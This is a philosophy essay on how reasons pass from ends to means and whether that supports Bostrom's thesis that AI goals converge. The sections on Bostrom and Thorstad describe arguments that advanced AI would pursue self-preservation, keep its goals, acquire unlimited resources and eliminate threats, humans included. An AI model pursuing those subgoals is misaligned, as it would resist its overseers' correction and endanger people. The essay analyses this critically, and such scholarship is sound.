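# How reasons pass from ends to means, and whether this makes AI goals converge

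## Reasons for ends, reasons for means, and the convergence thesis

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it is a means to something else. Someone who sets an alarm to catch an early train has one. Philosophers have long asked how such reasons arise from the ends they serve. The question reached a new audience when the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that advanced AI systems with very different goals would have instrumental reasons to do some of the same things, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.

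Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* uses an umbrella to illustrate how a person's reason to do something depends on both what she wants and whether the action helps her get it. A walker caught in the rain who wants to stay dry and has a working umbrella has a reason to put it up. She has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or if she would rather get wet.

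An end, or goal, is something an agent aims at for its own sake. A walker who puts up an umbrella to stay dry may care about staying dry only because she fears a cold, in which case staying dry is itself a means to a further end. In everyday speech the umbrella is the means, but philosophers usually use the word for the action of putting it up. An action can serve an end in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists causing the end (flicking a switch lights the room), making up part of it (playing one bar is part of playing the sonata), meeting a precondition (registering for a conference) and preventing an obstacle (a vaccination prevents an illness that might interrupt the school year). A means needs only some chance of helping to achieve the end. This matters for AI because money and computing power seldom guarantee that a goal will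 be achieved.

A final reason is any reason that is not instrumental. The reason to avoid pain, if there is one, is plausibly final, while the reason to swallow a painkiller is instrumental. Reasons of either kind favour an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause someone is a stronger reason to keep quiet.

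### Having a reason and being coherent

Thomas Nagel wrote in 1970 that if thirst gives a person a reason to drink, it also gives a reason for whatever enables the person to drink. Reasons, as he put it, transmit their influence from ends to means. John Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, quotes the passage and finds wide agreement that some reasons derive from others in this way, but much disagreement about the exact rule. Such a rule, called a transmission principle, states when a reason for an end yields a reason for a means. The rival principles differ over which means the reason passes to and how much of it passes.

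People often confuse this question with one about coherence. Suppose someone intends to reach an end, believes she will reach it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. She violates a requirement that her attitudes fit together, which applies whether or not her beliefs are true or her ends are worth having.

The two questions can get different answers. A woman who wants a gin and tonic might reach for a bottle that she believes holds gin but actually holds petrol. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic coheres with what she wants and believes, yet on any view that ties reasons to the actual facts, she has no reason to mix and drink them. Conversely, an agent may have a reason to take a highly effective route to its end that it has never heard of, but it is not incoherent for failing to take it.

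In a second case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he intends to press it, he is coherent. He has a reason to press it if reasons for ends come from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is of value. A transmission principle is compatible with either view, since it covers only what follows once there is a reason for the end.

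The coherence requirement is also narrower than it looks. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is not incoherent if he thinks he can go by sea. A dentist may intend to pull a tooth and believe that this will cause pain without intending the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not intend now to hand in the final paperwork, so long as she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes. Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be rare. Some philosophers think the usual statement of the requirement is too narrow and would extend it to desires and to beliefs about means that merely help. As usually stated, though, the requirement does not make it incoherent to forgo a helpful but unnecessary means.

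Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If coherence required him specifically to intend the killing, and he ought to do whatever coherence requires, then his own intention to stay in power would make it the case that he ought to intend a murder. Many philosophers avoid this result by giving the requirement wide scope: he must give up the intention to stay in power, revise the belief, or intend the killing. A transmission principle also differs from a coherence requirement in that it does not offer such a choice, since it takes a reason for the end as given and yields a reason for one particular thing, the means.

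### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's first claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. A highly intelligent machine could conceivably have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi without end, or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

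The orthogonality thesis is easier to accept given how narrowly Bostrom defines "intelligence". He means roughly instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that such a man could still be a superb planner. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. This is compatible with his thesis because an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. The thesis is about which combinations of planning ability and goals are possible, and it leaves open which goals, if any, an agent has good reason to pursue.

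Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is meant to show that even if goals can vary this freely, we can predict some of what an advanced system would do without knowing its goal. He argues that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, and he discusses five of them.

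The first instrumental goal is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The second is keeping one's present final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to serve a goal in the future if it still has that goal. Goal-content integrity has exceptions, though. For example, if potential partners can inspect an agent's goals and will deal only with someone who values keeping agreements for its own sake, the agent may have an instrumental reason to acquire that goal.

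Cognitive enhancement helps because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, although an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own. Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. He adds that what counts as an improvement depends on whose ends are in question, so the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so.

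The fifth is resource acquisition, which later arguments about danger rely on most. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and self-replicating space probes would make it very easy to gather more. Even a modest goal might not limit how much it acquired. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then spend further resources checking the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do and lost nothing by using the resources, it would have no reason to stop. Bostrom notes that this changes when resources are hard to reach or when rivals of similar power have already claimed them. But he concludes that even an agent that cares only about the digits of pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to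 eliminate threats to itself, and that human beings might be both a resource and a threat.

Bostrom claims that the subgoals raise the chance that the agent's goal comes about, but it is hard to say what that chance is higher than. He claims this for a wide range of goals and situations, not for all of them. Sharadin, who rejects Bostrom's conclusion, points out that critics therefore cannot refute the thesis by producing a single goal that gives no reason for dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent that wanted only to own nothing would have no reason to gather resources, but this would not refute the thesis. Bostrom is not quite consistent about how wide the range is. Just before the formal statement, he writes of "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal, which is much stronger than "many" and "a wide range".

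### From useful to having a reason

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of convergence, the second inferred from the first. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, across many goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Several later writers state the convergence thesis as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Thorstad thinks this inference needs a real argument, because agents usually have more than one goal. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

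Bostrom connects the two halves with the notion of a reason. In his summary of the thesis, agents with different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones *because* they have instrumental reasons to. He also says that greater intelligence makes this kind of prediction more useful, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and act on them. On this account, a subgoal's usefulness gives the agent a reason to pursue it, and the agent recognises that reason and acts on it. Thorstad's bank robbery raises a difficulty for the last step, from recognising a reason to acting on it. Even if the money gives him some reason to rob the bank, his other reasons easily outweigh it.

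An agent can have a reason to do something and not act on it, even when no stronger reason opposes it. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but who introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Transmission principles concern normative reasons. They can imply that an agent has a reason to acquire resources, but predicting that it will try to do so requires a further assumption about the agent.

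One could also try to leave reasons out, as Christian Tarsney (2025) nearly does in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats a convergent goal as one that is useful for a very wide range of further goals, and assumes that the agent is instrumentally rational. In his formal model, this means that it always chooses a course of action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The question of convergence is then what such an agent would probably do if its final goals were drawn at random. This approach needs no transmission principle, but it relies on the assumption of rationality, which Tarsney himself calls substantive. That assumption is far more demanding than the coherence requirement, because a maximiser must take any course that improves its prospects more than the alternatives would, whereas a merely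 coherent agent may pass up a helpful means whenever it believes it can manage without it.

The convergence thesis, as Bostrom put it, depends on a link between usefulness and reasons. A larger computer would produce more digits of pi, but it does not follow from this alone that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits has a reason to acquire one. Sharadin therefore asks for a "linking principle" between what promotes a goal and what an agent has instrumental reason to do. If the principle is that reasons pass from ends to means, the machine must first have a reason for its end, and philosophers dispute whether merely having a goal supplies one. Even if it does, the larger computer is helpful but not necessary, since the machine can keep calculating more slowly with the one it has. Whether the machine has a reason to get the larger computer therefore depends on whether reasons pass to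 means that are helpful but not necessary.

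## Which means inherit a reason: only necessary ones, or any that help

The most cautious answer is that a reason passes only to necessary means. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, call this Necessary Means Transmission. It holds that if an agent has a reason to do something, she also has a reason to take any action that is a necessary means to doing it. They count as a means anything the agent can intentionally do, or leave undone, that will help bring about the end. If an island can be reached only by boat, a reason to go there gives the agent a reason to board a boat. The principle is widely accepted, and it would be odd to think that someone has a reason to be on the island but no reason to do the one thing that could get her there.

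This claim implies only that there is some reason for the means, which may be weak or strong. Some philosophers go further and hold that a necessary means inherits the full strength of the reason for the end.

### Whether a necessary means inherits the full weight

Benjamin Kiesewetter defended the stronger view in 2015. His main claim was that if a person ought to do something, all things considered, and a certain action is necessary for it, then she also ought to take that action, all things considered.

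He supported this with the principle that if someone has a reason to do one thing, she has an equally strong reason not to do anything incompatible with it. For example, if she can't go to both the Radiohead concert and the Portishead concert, a good reason to go to the first is also a reason not to go to the second. Now suppose a patient ought to see her doctor today and must take the day off work to do so. Since she can't both see the doctor and go to work, her reason to see the doctor is an equally strong reason not to go to work, which amounts to a reason to take the day off. If her reasons for seeing the doctor are decisive, so are her reasons for taking the day off.

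The doctor example comes from John Broome, who added a complication. If the patient takes the day off, she will not go to the doctor. She will be free to go, but she will sit at home feeling anxious and get no work done. A day off without seeing the doctor is worse in every relevant respect than a day at work. Should she still take the day off?

Many people feel that she ought not to. The natural defense of that verdict is actualism, the view that what a person ought to do now can depend on what she will freely do later. Possibilists hold that it depends instead on what she will be able to do. The patient will be able to see the doctor, so for a possibilist it is irrelevant that she won't.

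Kiesewetter argued that the actualist verdict does not fit the role that judgements about what one ought to do play in deliberation. On that verdict, the patient ought to see the doctor and also ought to go to work, although she can't do both. A judgement about what one ought to do, in the relevant sense, concludes deliberation, so a rational person who makes it forms the matching intention. If the patient believed she ought to do each, she would have to intend two things she knows to be incompatible, or else fail to intend something she thinks she ought to do. Either would be irrational, so simply believing the truth about what she ought to do would make her irrational. Kiesewetter concluded that if someone ought to do each of two things, it must be possible for her to do both.

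The pointless day off still seems like a mistake. Kiesewetter's explanation was that the patient ought to make sure that she does not take the day off if she will not see the doctor. She can satisfy this conditional requirement by seeing the doctor, so it does not follow that she ought to go to work. But if she stays at home all day, she violates it, so she goes wrong in more than one way.

White (2017), in *Transmission Failures*, argues that this explanation fails because the conditional requirement is trivial. If the patient ought to see the doctor, then she ought to make true any statement that begins "if she will not see the doctor", since going to the doctor makes it true. So she also ought to make sure that if she will not see the doctor, she wears a tinfoil hat. Yet nobody thinks that a patient who skips the doctor and puts on a tinfoil hat has got something right. The requirement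 about the day off would also hold if the patient were contagious and staying home were better for her than going to work. It therefore can't explain why a wasted day off is worse than a day at work.

White also denies that the actualist verdict makes anyone irrational for believing the truth. The patient is already irrational, because she will not do what she thinks she should. Her belief that she ought to go to work is a response to that failure. If she firmly intended to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that she ought to go to work, and she would not need to intend to go. So she is never rationally required to intend both to see the doctor and to go to work.

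He then offers two counterexamples to the principle about strength. In one, an agent has four options, W, X, Y and Z, each of which would achieve her end equally well, and she needs only one of them. She could do W, X and Y together, but Z rules out the other three. On Kiesewetter's principle, she has three reasons against Z (one from each option it rules out) but only one against each of the others, so she ought not to do Z. This can't be right, because she needs only one option, so it makes no difference that she could combine W, X and Y.

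In the other counterexample, two patients of a country doctor are about to give birth at home. They live far apart, so she can reach only one of them. One has a much higher risk of complications, which gives the doctor a stronger reason to go to her. On Kiesewetter's principle, the doctor then has an equally strong reason *not* to attend the lower-risk patient, and it outweighs her reason to attend that patient. But suppose the doctor helps neither and goes home to bed. She can't justify failing to help the lower-risk patient, even in part, by pointing out that someone else needed her more.

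The two-births case is more troubling for Kiesewetter. A defender could say that the reasons for W, X and Y all come from a single end and so should not be added together, but the case of the doctor who goes home to bed involves no such counting mistake. White's diagnosis is that a reason for one option counts against another only to the extent that the agent would be giving up the second for the sake of the first. The doctor is not neglecting the lower-risk patient in order to help the other one. Likewise, Broome's patient would not be missing work in order to see her doctor, so her reasons to see the doctor do not support taking the day off.

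White does not endorse actualism as a general theory, and he applies his argument only to people whose own irrationality will keep them from achieving the end. Kiesewetter answered his critics in 2018 and maintains that their objections fail.

White explicitly argues only against the claim that the patient *ought* to take the day off, so someone could accept his conclusion and still hold that she has some weaker reason to take it. But his diagnosis rules out even a weak reason. If her reasons to see the doctor have no bearing on whether to go to work, Necessary Means Transmission fails for agents who will not take the other steps that the end requires. Niko Kolodny, who also rejects the claim of equal weight, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. On his view, whether reasons transmit depends on whether the means makes the end more probable. If it is certain that the patient will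 not go to the doctor, taking the day off does not make it any more likely that she will.

### Plans that help

Necessary Means Transmission also seems to leave out many of the reasons people have. Someone who has a reason to be in Oxford could drive, take the train or bus, or ask a friend for a lift. None of these is necessary, yet it would be strange to say she has no reason to do any of them.

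Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes a more generous rule, the facilitative principle. When someone has an undefeated reason for an action, she has a reason to follow "any one (but only one)" of the available plans that would facilitate it. A plan is a series of steps that brings her to the point where she can act, such as getting out of her chair, filling the car with petrol and driving to Oxford. Raz does not distinguish means from preconditions and other helpful steps.

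A reason is undefeated if no competing reason beats it, though it may tie with others. Raz imagines choosing between three good films when there is time for only one. His reasons to see A and B are equally strong, and both are stronger than his reason to see C. He has a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C. He still has a reason to *see* C, because it is a good film, but stronger reasons defeat that one, so he has no reason to do anything that would help him see it.

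The phrase "any one (but only one)" is ambiguous. Broome took it to mean that there is a reason for just one of the plans, presumably the best. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz replied to his critics that this reading was too charitable and that his principle does imply a reason for each plan. The agent just has no reason to carry out more than one of them. For example, once he has a ticket for A, he has a better reason to see A than to see B. This defeats his reason to see B, so he loses his reason to buy a ticket for B.

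The reasons for different plans need not be equally strong, because each plan has its own drawbacks and side benefits. Raz therefore does not accept that a means inherits the full weight of the reason for the end. He also holds that we have a reason to adopt a plan only while it is feasible and has a reasonable chance of success. Someone may have a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, but if a strike has grounded the planes, he has no reason to buy a ticket for today's flight. An agent has a reason to take a single step within a plan only if he has adopted the plan and is still pursuing it. Raz can therefore easily answer Broome's doctor case. The patient is not pursuing any plan to see the doctor, so she has no reason to take the day off. Raz adds in a footnote that if someone is certain not to do something, that person has no reason to facilitate it, even if he could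 do it.

Raz supports the principle with the case of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. This is true even if feeding the child is not one of her ends. (Raz denies that having an end creates a reason, which is a separate dispute.) He then extends the point to worthwhile things that are optional. Annabel could spend her free time reading Conrad's *Lord Jim* or Hardy. Raz argues that she has a reason to read Conrad, and therefore a reason to take steps that would make it possible.

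These cases don't fully support the principle. Buying food is close to being a necessary means of feeding a child, so Necessary Means Transmission could explain Annabel's reason just as well. In the Conrad case, the end is optional, but the steps that make the reading possible may still be necessary. Raz bases his claim that there is a reason for each alternative plan on a more general idea, that people have a reason to do whatever will make them conform to the reasons that apply to them. He regards this idea as fundamental to practical reasoning.

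Kiesewetter and Gertken state that general thought as a principle they call Liberal Transmission: if an agent has a final reason to do something, and a certain action is a means to doing it, then the agent has a reason to take that action. They take the name from Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011), where it refers to a closely related principle.

Liberal Transmission is more permissive than Raz's facilitative principle in two ways. First, it does not require the original reason to be undefeated. For example, a reason to see film C would yield a reason to buy a ticket for C, even though A and B are better. Second, it applies to any single action that helps, however little, whereas the facilitative principle applies primarily to whole plans with a reasonable chance of success. Liberal Transmission is also stricter in one way, because it applies only when the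 original reason is final.

Something like the "only one" clause also applies to Liberal Transmission. Once the traveller is in Oxford, nothing she does can be a means of getting there, so she no longer has that reason to take the other routes. Kiesewetter and Gertken also point out that Raz does not always follow his own restriction. He denies that we have any reason to facilitate what we have only a defeated reason to do, but he relies on an inference that ignores this when he argues against rival views.

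### Too many reasons

The main objection to both permissive principles is that they imply reasons that do not seem to exist. Broome imagines someone who has an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. He could do so by eating the tasty lunch on the table in front of him, or by killing himself. The facilitative principle implies that he has a reason to kill himself, though perhaps a weak one. Broome thinks the person plainly has no such reason.

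Rippon gives some less drastic examples. Someone may have a reason to tell a joke at dinner but no reason to tell a racist one. She may have a reason to go to a party and have a drink, but no reason to drink petrol. She may have a reason to get money to buy a lottery ticket, but no reason to get it by selling the lottery ticket she already has.

A defender might question whether the reason to tell a joke is a final reason. Kiesewetter and Gertken therefore start from the reasons to avoid pain and to keep a promise, which are better candidates. In their first case, a president with a mild headache could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would immediately kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Both would end the headache, so on Liberal Transmission he has a reason to launch the missile. In their second case, a man has promised his friend a birthday surprise, and one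 way to keep the promise is to cut off his own hand and give it to him.

Limiting transmission to undefeated reasons, as Raz does, would not help. No competing reason defeats the president's reason to get rid of his headache, since he can do so harmlessly by taking the pill. Limiting transmission to means that are sure to work would not help either, because the missile is sure to work.

Raz accepted these implications. In his reply to Broome, he argues that, except in special cases, whether there is a reason for an action does not depend on the reasons against it. Lunch being a better way to avoid hunger shows that the man should eat lunch, not that he has no reason to kill himself. Raz also suggests that Broome's example persuades us because the reasons to stay alive are usually so strong. Suppose someone's only reason to stay alive is that he can water a beautiful flower this evening, which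 will give passers-by some pleasure before it dies a day or so later. Is it still clear that he has no reason to kill himself to avoid hunger?

Another possible defence is to redescribe the original reason. Perhaps the president only had a reason to avoid pain *in ways that do not place needless burdens on himself and others*. Launching a missile is not a means to that, so Liberal Transmission would not give him a reason to do it. Kiesewetter and Gertken accept that this might be right in particular cases, but not as a general defence. Someone can construct a new counterexample from any means that is almost useless, very wasteful or otherwise objectionable, so every final reason would need a long qualification to exclude all such means. They find this artificial, and it conflicts with the ordinary judgement that people have an unqualified reason to keep their promises.

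The more common defence, from Mark Schroeder, relies on the difference between what a remark strictly means and what a speaker conveys by making it. When people say there is a reason to do something, they usually convey that the reason is weighty enough to matter to the decision. Saying that the president had a reason to launch the missile would therefore be seriously misleading, but it could still be true. On Schroeder's view, the president does have a reason to launch the missile, and this seems false only because the reason is far too weak to be worth mentioning.

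Kiesewetter and Gertken make two points in reply. The first is that people often mention very weak reasons without sounding odd. Suppose someone can save either a thousand valuable paintings or one other valuable painting. The reasons for saving the thousand are vastly stronger, but it still sounds natural to say there is also a reason to save the one. So people don't generally avoid calling something a reason when much stronger reasons oppose it. Schroeder's defenders could try to define "weighty enough to matter" without comparing a reason to its competitors, but they would have to say how.

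Their second point is that a speaker can cancel what a remark would normally suggest. She can say beforehand that by calling something "a reason" she does not mean to suggest it is strong enough to play a significant role in the decision. Even then, the headache does not seem to give the president a reason to launch the missile. If the original intuition had come only from the misleading suggestion, it should have faded once the speaker cancelled it.

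This is good but inconclusive evidence against Schroeder's explanation. People who are used to hearing "a reason" as "a fairly good reason" might keep hearing it that way even after a speaker says they mean something weaker. Kiesewetter and Gertken claim only that the extra reasons are a considerable disadvantage of Liberal Transmission, which could still be worth accepting if nothing else explained the reasons we do have.

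Rippon offers an explanation of why anyone would believe in the extra reasons to begin with. He blames the English word "or". The instructions on a ready meal might say to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty. Someone who reads them has a reason to microwave the meal and a reason to bake it, and no reason to do both. "You can have milk or lemon in your tea" works in the same way, since it permits each. But "or" can also mean merely that at least one of two things is the case. Now consider someone who reasons as follows:

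1. I have a reason to tell a joke.
2. I can do that by telling a clean joke or a racist one.
3. So I have a reason to tell a clean joke or a racist one.
4. So I have a reason to tell a clean joke, and I have a reason to tell a racist one.

The step to the last line works only if "or" in line 3 presents each joke as an option that the reason supports, as "or" does in the instructions on the packet. But the first two lines establish only that there is a reason for him to tell at least one of the jokes, and that reason need not favour each of them. Rippon's diagnosis shows how people could come to believe in a permissive principle by mistake, but it would not persuade someone like Schroeder, who accepts the extra reasons because they follow from a theory he holds on other grounds.

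Raz also considers the worry that people with so many instrumental reasons would be irrational for not intending to act on them. He replies that this ties reasons too closely to intentions. In his example, he decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight. He could go by underground, bus, taxi or on foot, and with two hours to spare he does not yet intend to go in any of these ways. This is not irrational, even if he has a reason for each.

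Liberal Transmission starts only from *final* reasons in order to avoid a different problem. Suppose someone has a final reason to make his friend happy. Buying a present is a means to that, stealing money from the friend is a means to buying the present, and killing the friend is a means to stealing the money. If instrumental reasons could produce further instrumental reasons, his reason to make his friend happy would give him a reason to kill his friend. The philosopher Matthew Bedke, who credits the point to James Dreier, calls this the problem of subversion. The solution is to require each means to serve the final reason directly. Killing the friend is not a means to making him happy, so Liberal Transmission yields no reason to do it.

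The repair removes the reason for the killing, but it may leave a reason for the theft. If the friend never notices the missing money and loves the present, then stealing from him did help to make him happy, so there are still too many reasons. On Raz's principle, the chain would stop at the theft, because the reasons against stealing from a friend presumably defeat the reason for it. There would then be no reason to do anything that facilitated the theft. Necessary Means Transmission avoids the problem. If the killing were necessary for the theft, and the theft for the friend's happiness, then the killing would be necessary for his happiness too. Since a dead friend can't be happy, no chain of necessary means could lead from the reason to make him happy to a reason to kill him.

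### A reason to take some means or other

If Liberal Transmission is too permissive and Necessary Means Transmission is too strict, there may be something in between. Kiesewetter and Gertken propose three principles, two of which concern the best ways of reaching an end:

- **Best Means Transmission:** if an agent has a final reason to do something, then the agent has a reason to take any step that is a necessary part of *every* optimal sufficient means to it.
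- **Optimal Means Transmission:** if an agent has a final reason to do something, then the agent has a reason to take any step that is a necessary part of *an* optimal sufficient means to it.

Best Means Transmission and Optimal Means Transmission differ when there is a tie for the best means. Suppose the train and the bus are tied as the best ways for a traveller to get to Oxford, and both leave from the railway station. On Best Means Transmission, she has a reason to go to the station, because both routes include it. On Optimal Means Transmission, she also has a reason to buy a train ticket and a reason to buy a bus ticket.

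Kiesewetter and Gertken say that a good means is effective, uses the agent's resources efficiently, and fits well with the agent's other final reasons, though they do not define "optimal". The missile is therefore not an optimal cure for a headache. We also can't tell whether a means is optimal by looking at one end alone, because an efficient means might be worse overall than a less efficient one if it would rule out something else worth doing. So on these two principles, the fact that a larger computer would help a machine calculate pi would not be enough to show that the machine has a reason to get one.

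Neither principle covers people who take a means that is good enough but not the best. A traveller who takes a slow coach to Oxford still seems to have done something that her reason to be there supported. This is the job of the third principle:

- **Generic Instrumental Reason:** if an agent has a final reason to do something, then the agent has a reason to take means to it.

This is a reason to take *some* means, not a reason to take each of them. The president has a reason to do something about his headache, and launching the missile would do something about it, but it does not follow that he has a reason to launch the missile.

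Generic Instrumental Reason doesn't by itself imply Liberal Transmission. Suppose the president has a reason to take some means to curing the headache, and launching the missile is one such means. It follows that he has a reason to launch it only if a reason to do something is also a reason to do it in each particular way, or if reasons pass to every means. The first assumption would give anyone with a reason to tell a joke a reason to tell a racist one. The second is Liberal Transmission itself. Someone arguing for Liberal Transmission can't assume either.

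Kiesewetter and Gertken test the principles with a case in which someone can rescue a person on an island miles away. She can take a boat, which is quick, or swim, which would take several hours and be extremely exhausting. The principles differ on whether she has a reason to swim.

| Principle | Reason to take the boat? | Reason to swim? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary Means Transmission | No, because she could swim | No, because she could take the boat |
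| Facilitative principle | Yes | Yes, if she has a reasonable chance of getting there |
| Liberal Transmission | Yes | Yes |
| Best Means and Optimal Means Transmission | Yes | No |
| Generic Instrumental Reason | Only a reason to take some means | Only a reason to take some means |

Necessary Means Transmission handles this case badly because it yields no reason to take the boat. People often cite results like this to support Liberal Transmission, since we clearly have reasons to take some means that are not necessary. But the other principles can account for those reasons. On Best Means Transmission, the rescuer has a reason to take the boat. If she swims instead, she still does something she has a reason to do, which is to take a means of saving the person.

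A more specific argument for Liberal Transmission, inspired by Bedke, is that the rescuer surely has more reason to swim to the island than to do nothing to save the person. If so, it seems she must have some reason to swim.

Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" is ambiguous. Suppose you have promised to help your neighbour Paul with his garden. You also have a weaker reason to help George with his, because it would make the work less tiring for him. But your ex-spouse will be at Paul's house, and if you go too, it will cause everyone enough trouble to outweigh your promise. You then have more reason to help George than Paul in the sense that helping George is the better choice, all things considered. But if "more reason" refers only to the strength of what favours each option, you do not, because your promise to Paul is still a stronger reason than making George's work less tiring.

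When "more reason" means "the better choice overall", you can have more reason to do something even when you have no reason to do it. You may have no reason to touch your nose, but you have more reason to do that than to kill an innocent person, because the reasons against killing are so strong. Similarly, the rescuer has a reason to take some means of saving the person, which counts against taking none, and this reason is stronger than her reasons against swimming. So swimming is better than doing nothing, even if nothing favours swimming in particular. A defender of Liberal Transmission could insist that there is more reason to swim in the other sense, meaning that the considerations in favour of swimming itself are stronger, but whether there are any such considerations is what is in dispute.

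This explanation has a drawback, which Kiesewetter and Gertken acknowledge. It assumes that a reason to do one thing counts, with equal strength, against anything incompatible with it. White attacked that principle with his example of the tired country doctor. The explanation probably survives his attack, because he allows that a reason for one option counts against another when the agent would be giving up the second for the sake of the first. Someone who decides not to stand by while the person on the island needs rescuing is deciding to take some means of rescue, so the two decisions are very closely connected.

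The last argument for Liberal Transmission, which originates in Raz's work, is about what it takes to act for a reason. If the rescuer swims to the island because she knows this is a way to save the person, she is swimming for a reason. If she has no false beliefs, it seems to follow that there is a reason for her to swim.

Kiesewetter and Gertken agree that she swims for a reason but deny that there must be a reason to swim. They think it is enough that swimming is a *way of doing* something she has a reason to do. They compare her to Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass had decisive reason to eat one of the piles but no decisive reason to eat either one in particular. It could still have eaten the left pile, guided by its decisive reason to eat one of them. If decisive reasons can guide an agent to an option they do not specifically favour, presumably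 weaker reasons can too. Likewise, the president who launches a missile to cure his headache acts for a reason, even though he has no reason to launch a missile.

A defender of Liberal Transmission might object to the comparison with the ass. The ass does seem to have some reason to eat the pile on the left, though not a decisive one, and perhaps that reason would guide it there. Optimal Means Transmission also implies that it has this reason, since the two piles are equally good. So the case does not show that an agent can act for a reason when nothing specifically favours what it does. The president's case would show this, but only to someone who already agrees that he has no reason to launch the missile. The argument from acting for a reason is therefore harder to dismiss than the other two, though a defender of Liberal Transmission still has to answer the cases of the missile and the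 severed hand.

Any necessary means is part of every sufficient means, and so part of every optimal one, which is why Necessary Means Transmission follows from Best Means Transmission. Best Means Transmission in turn follows from Optimal Means Transmission, because whatever is part of every optimal means is part of at least one. Kiesewetter and Gertken are hopeful that Generic Instrumental Reason follows as well, but this depends on whether "taking some means" is itself a means. On all of these principles, whether there is a reason to take a particular means depends on what else the agent could do. If someone takes the boat away and swimming is the only way left to reach the island, even Necessary Means Transmission gives the rescuer a reason to swim.

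## What it is for an action to promote an end

All these principles assume that we can tell when an action helps to bring about an end. That is easy when a boat will take a rescuer to an island. It is harder when an action only improves someone's chances, because we have to say what the chances are better than. Bostrom's convergence thesis doesn't specify that comparison.

Philosophers use the word "promotion" for the relation between a helpful action and the end it serves. Luke Elson introduces it with a raffle in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019). Rhys has a reason to win a bicycle, which is the only prize in a fair raffle with 500 tickets, and he is first in line to buy them. If he buys n tickets, his chance of winning is n/500. Leaving his other reasons aside, he clearly has a reason to buy all the tickets and no reason to buy none. An account of promotion should also determine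 whether he has a reason to buy a number in between, such as 50, and whether he has more reason to buy 400 than 300.

Elson ties the meaning of "promote" to reasons. If someone has a reason to bring about an outcome, she has an instrumental reason to do whatever would promote it, and more reason to do what would promote it more. Sharadin uses "promotionalism" for the similar view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of her goals. He thinks almost everyone accepts this view. Because of this link, philosophers often test an account of promotion by asking whether it implies that people have the reasons they seem to have.

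Most accounts of promotion are probabilistic and have the same form. An action A promotes a goal G if and only if

Pr(G given A) > B

where B, the baseline, is the probability that the action has to exceed. DiPaolo and Behrends, in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, call the problem of specifying B the Baseline Question.

The probabilities could be objective chances or a particular person's degrees of confidence. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019), allow both. Objective chances determine what in fact promotes a goal, while degrees of confidence determine what promotes it from that person's point of view. Drinking from the bottle of petrol promotes the woman's goal of having a gin and tonic only in the second sense.

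### Compared with doing nothing

Mark Schroeder proposed in 2007 that an action promotes a goal when the goal is more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing:

Pr(G given A) > Pr(G given that the agent does nothing)

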